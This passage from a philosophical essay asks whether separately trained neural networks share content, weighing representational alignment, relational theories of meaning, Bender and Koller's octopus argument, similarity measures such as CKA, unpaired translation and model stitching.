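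On some theories, perfectly aligned states can differ in content, so alignment alone doesn't show that two networks share a content, even if we leave open which content that is. In a sealed pot, for example, temperature and pressure rise and fall together. Suppose one network is trained to keep the temperature right for cooking and another to keep the pressure safe, and each develops a state that rises and falls with both. On Shea's theory, one state could represent temperature and the other pressure, because different relations explain how the two networks do their jobs. For externalists, language models trained on matching text on Earth and Twin Earth are another example.

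Landau and Keren therefore want researchers to identify the states that carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure, and trace what later parts of the network do with them. They doubt it makes sense to assess a network's content without reference to any task. Someone who rejects teleosemantics needn't accept all of this, but any theory on which content depends at least partly on use requires more than comparing activations.

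### Meaning as a place among others

Ramidi and Scharp are more optimistic, and argue that networks trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings share an "invariant semantic structure". Their evidence is that items have similar relations to each other in the different networks' vector spaces, and that simple transformations, such as rotation, can bring these spaces close together. They point out that if we train the same network twice from different random starting points, its vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, but the vector's relations to the others will be much the same. They conclude that the information in a vector is "relational, not absolute".

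As a theory of content, this is much like Churchland's, in which a state means "kettle" because of its place among the states for teapots, steam and everything else. It explains why alignment would matter to content, but Fodor and Lepore's objection applies to it too, since the same arrangement could represent some other subject matter. A match between neighbour lists alone rules out even fewer alternatives.

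Ramidi and Scharp also appeal to the causal history that produced the shared arrangement, which they think determines what the states are about. Kettles and steam occur together in kitchens, so people experience them together and write the words "kettle" and "steam" together. The same pattern reaches photographs through the people who take them. For Ramidi and Scharp, the resulting representations are about kettles because kettles were involved in the right way in producing them. Their account is therefore largely externalist, and like other causal theories it needs an explanation of what counts as the right way.

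They also reject the Platonic interpretation, and separate five claims that are easy to confuse:

1. Different networks share a structure.
2. The amount of shared structure is growing.
3. The shared structure represents the world accurately.
4. Its accuracy is increasing.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

Ramidi and Scharp defend only the first claim, so some of the results about chance, which mainly concern whether similarity grows as models improve, don't count against them. They argue against the fifth by pointing out that "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English as in Portuguese, and that pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, although there are no dragons. This seems a good objection to treating everything in the shared structure as part of reality. It also shows that we can't tell from an expression's place in the structure whether it refers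 to anything.

Ramidi and Scharp acknowledge that the structure might not be universal. Networks may look alike because researchers train them by similar methods and on data from human beings. For example, ordinary photographs record only the light that people can see, and nearly all texts describe life on Earth. Ramidi and Scharp suggest training networks in simulated worlds, where researchers know the underlying facts and could test whether networks that receive different kinds of data recover those facts.

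Bender and Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that it couldn't understand a message about coconuts, because it has never seen one. Ramidi and Scharp's boldest claim is that if the octopus had a camera, it could work out what a coconut looks like without having seen one. It would do this by finding a transformation that matched the arrangement of its pictures with the arrangement of the islanders' words.

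Work on matching images and words without paired examples suggests that this is possible, although the results so far suggest that the octopus would make many mistakes. But the procedure only transfers content that the octopus already has. Ramidi and Scharp say that the octopus must know what the vectors in one space refer to before it can interpret those in the other. If its pictures had no content, matching them with words would only connect two uninterpreted spaces.

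### Who chooses the measure?

Two networks can agree on every input's nearest neighbours and still have a CKA score close to chance, so whether they are alike depends on the measure. It can also depend on the layer, the number of neighbours and how researchers prepare the data. This may look as if content depends on an actual interpreter after all, in this case the researcher.

The choice of a measure doesn't by itself make the result subjective. Two pans can have the same temperature but different weights, and a cook who compares their temperatures doesn't make them equal. Similarly, once researchers have chosen a measure and a set of inputs, the networks determine the score. But people who ask whether two minds share a thought are asking about one particular kind of similarity, and nothing in a measure's definition proves that it captures that kind.

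Unpaired translation is a good answer to the worry about who pairs the points, because it removes some of the researcher's influence. Vec2vec was trained without information about which vectors belonged together, so the match it found must come from the spaces themselves. Researchers still restrict the kinds of translation the method can learn, because without restrictions some function would pair the vectors in any way we like. But a restricted method that finds thousands of correct matches without any example pairs has found a correspondence that already existed between the spaces.

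A translation between the networks' vectors doesn't show that correctly matched states have the same content. If we reinterpreted both networks by the same permutation, their states would still match. Like the similarity scores, a translation compares the vectors without testing what either network does with them.

Two networks can use their states in the same way even when the geometry of those states differs. A network can stretch its whole space in one direction and undo the stretch in the next layer, which changes the distances inside it but not its outputs. Shi and colleagues found this kind of difference in very simple networks trained to reproduce their input. When they trained pairs of these networks without any extra constraint, none of the 48 pairs met their criterion for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they used. When they added a standard penalty on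 large weights, the networks reliably agreed given enough data. A functional-role theorist would have no reason to say that the stretched and unstretched networks differ in content, since the next layer undoes the stretch.

For such a theorist, a better test is to join two networks. In model stitching, researchers run an input through the early layers of one network, convert the result with a simple added layer, and feed it into the later layers of another. If the second network answers as well as before, it can use the first network's states in place of its own. Researchers still have to decide how powerful the added layer may be, since a powerful one could do much of the computation itself. According to Usama and Chang, stitching succeeds in the early and middle layers but fails in the late ones. Two language models might therefore process a question about boiling water in much the same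 way at first, then work out the answer differently.
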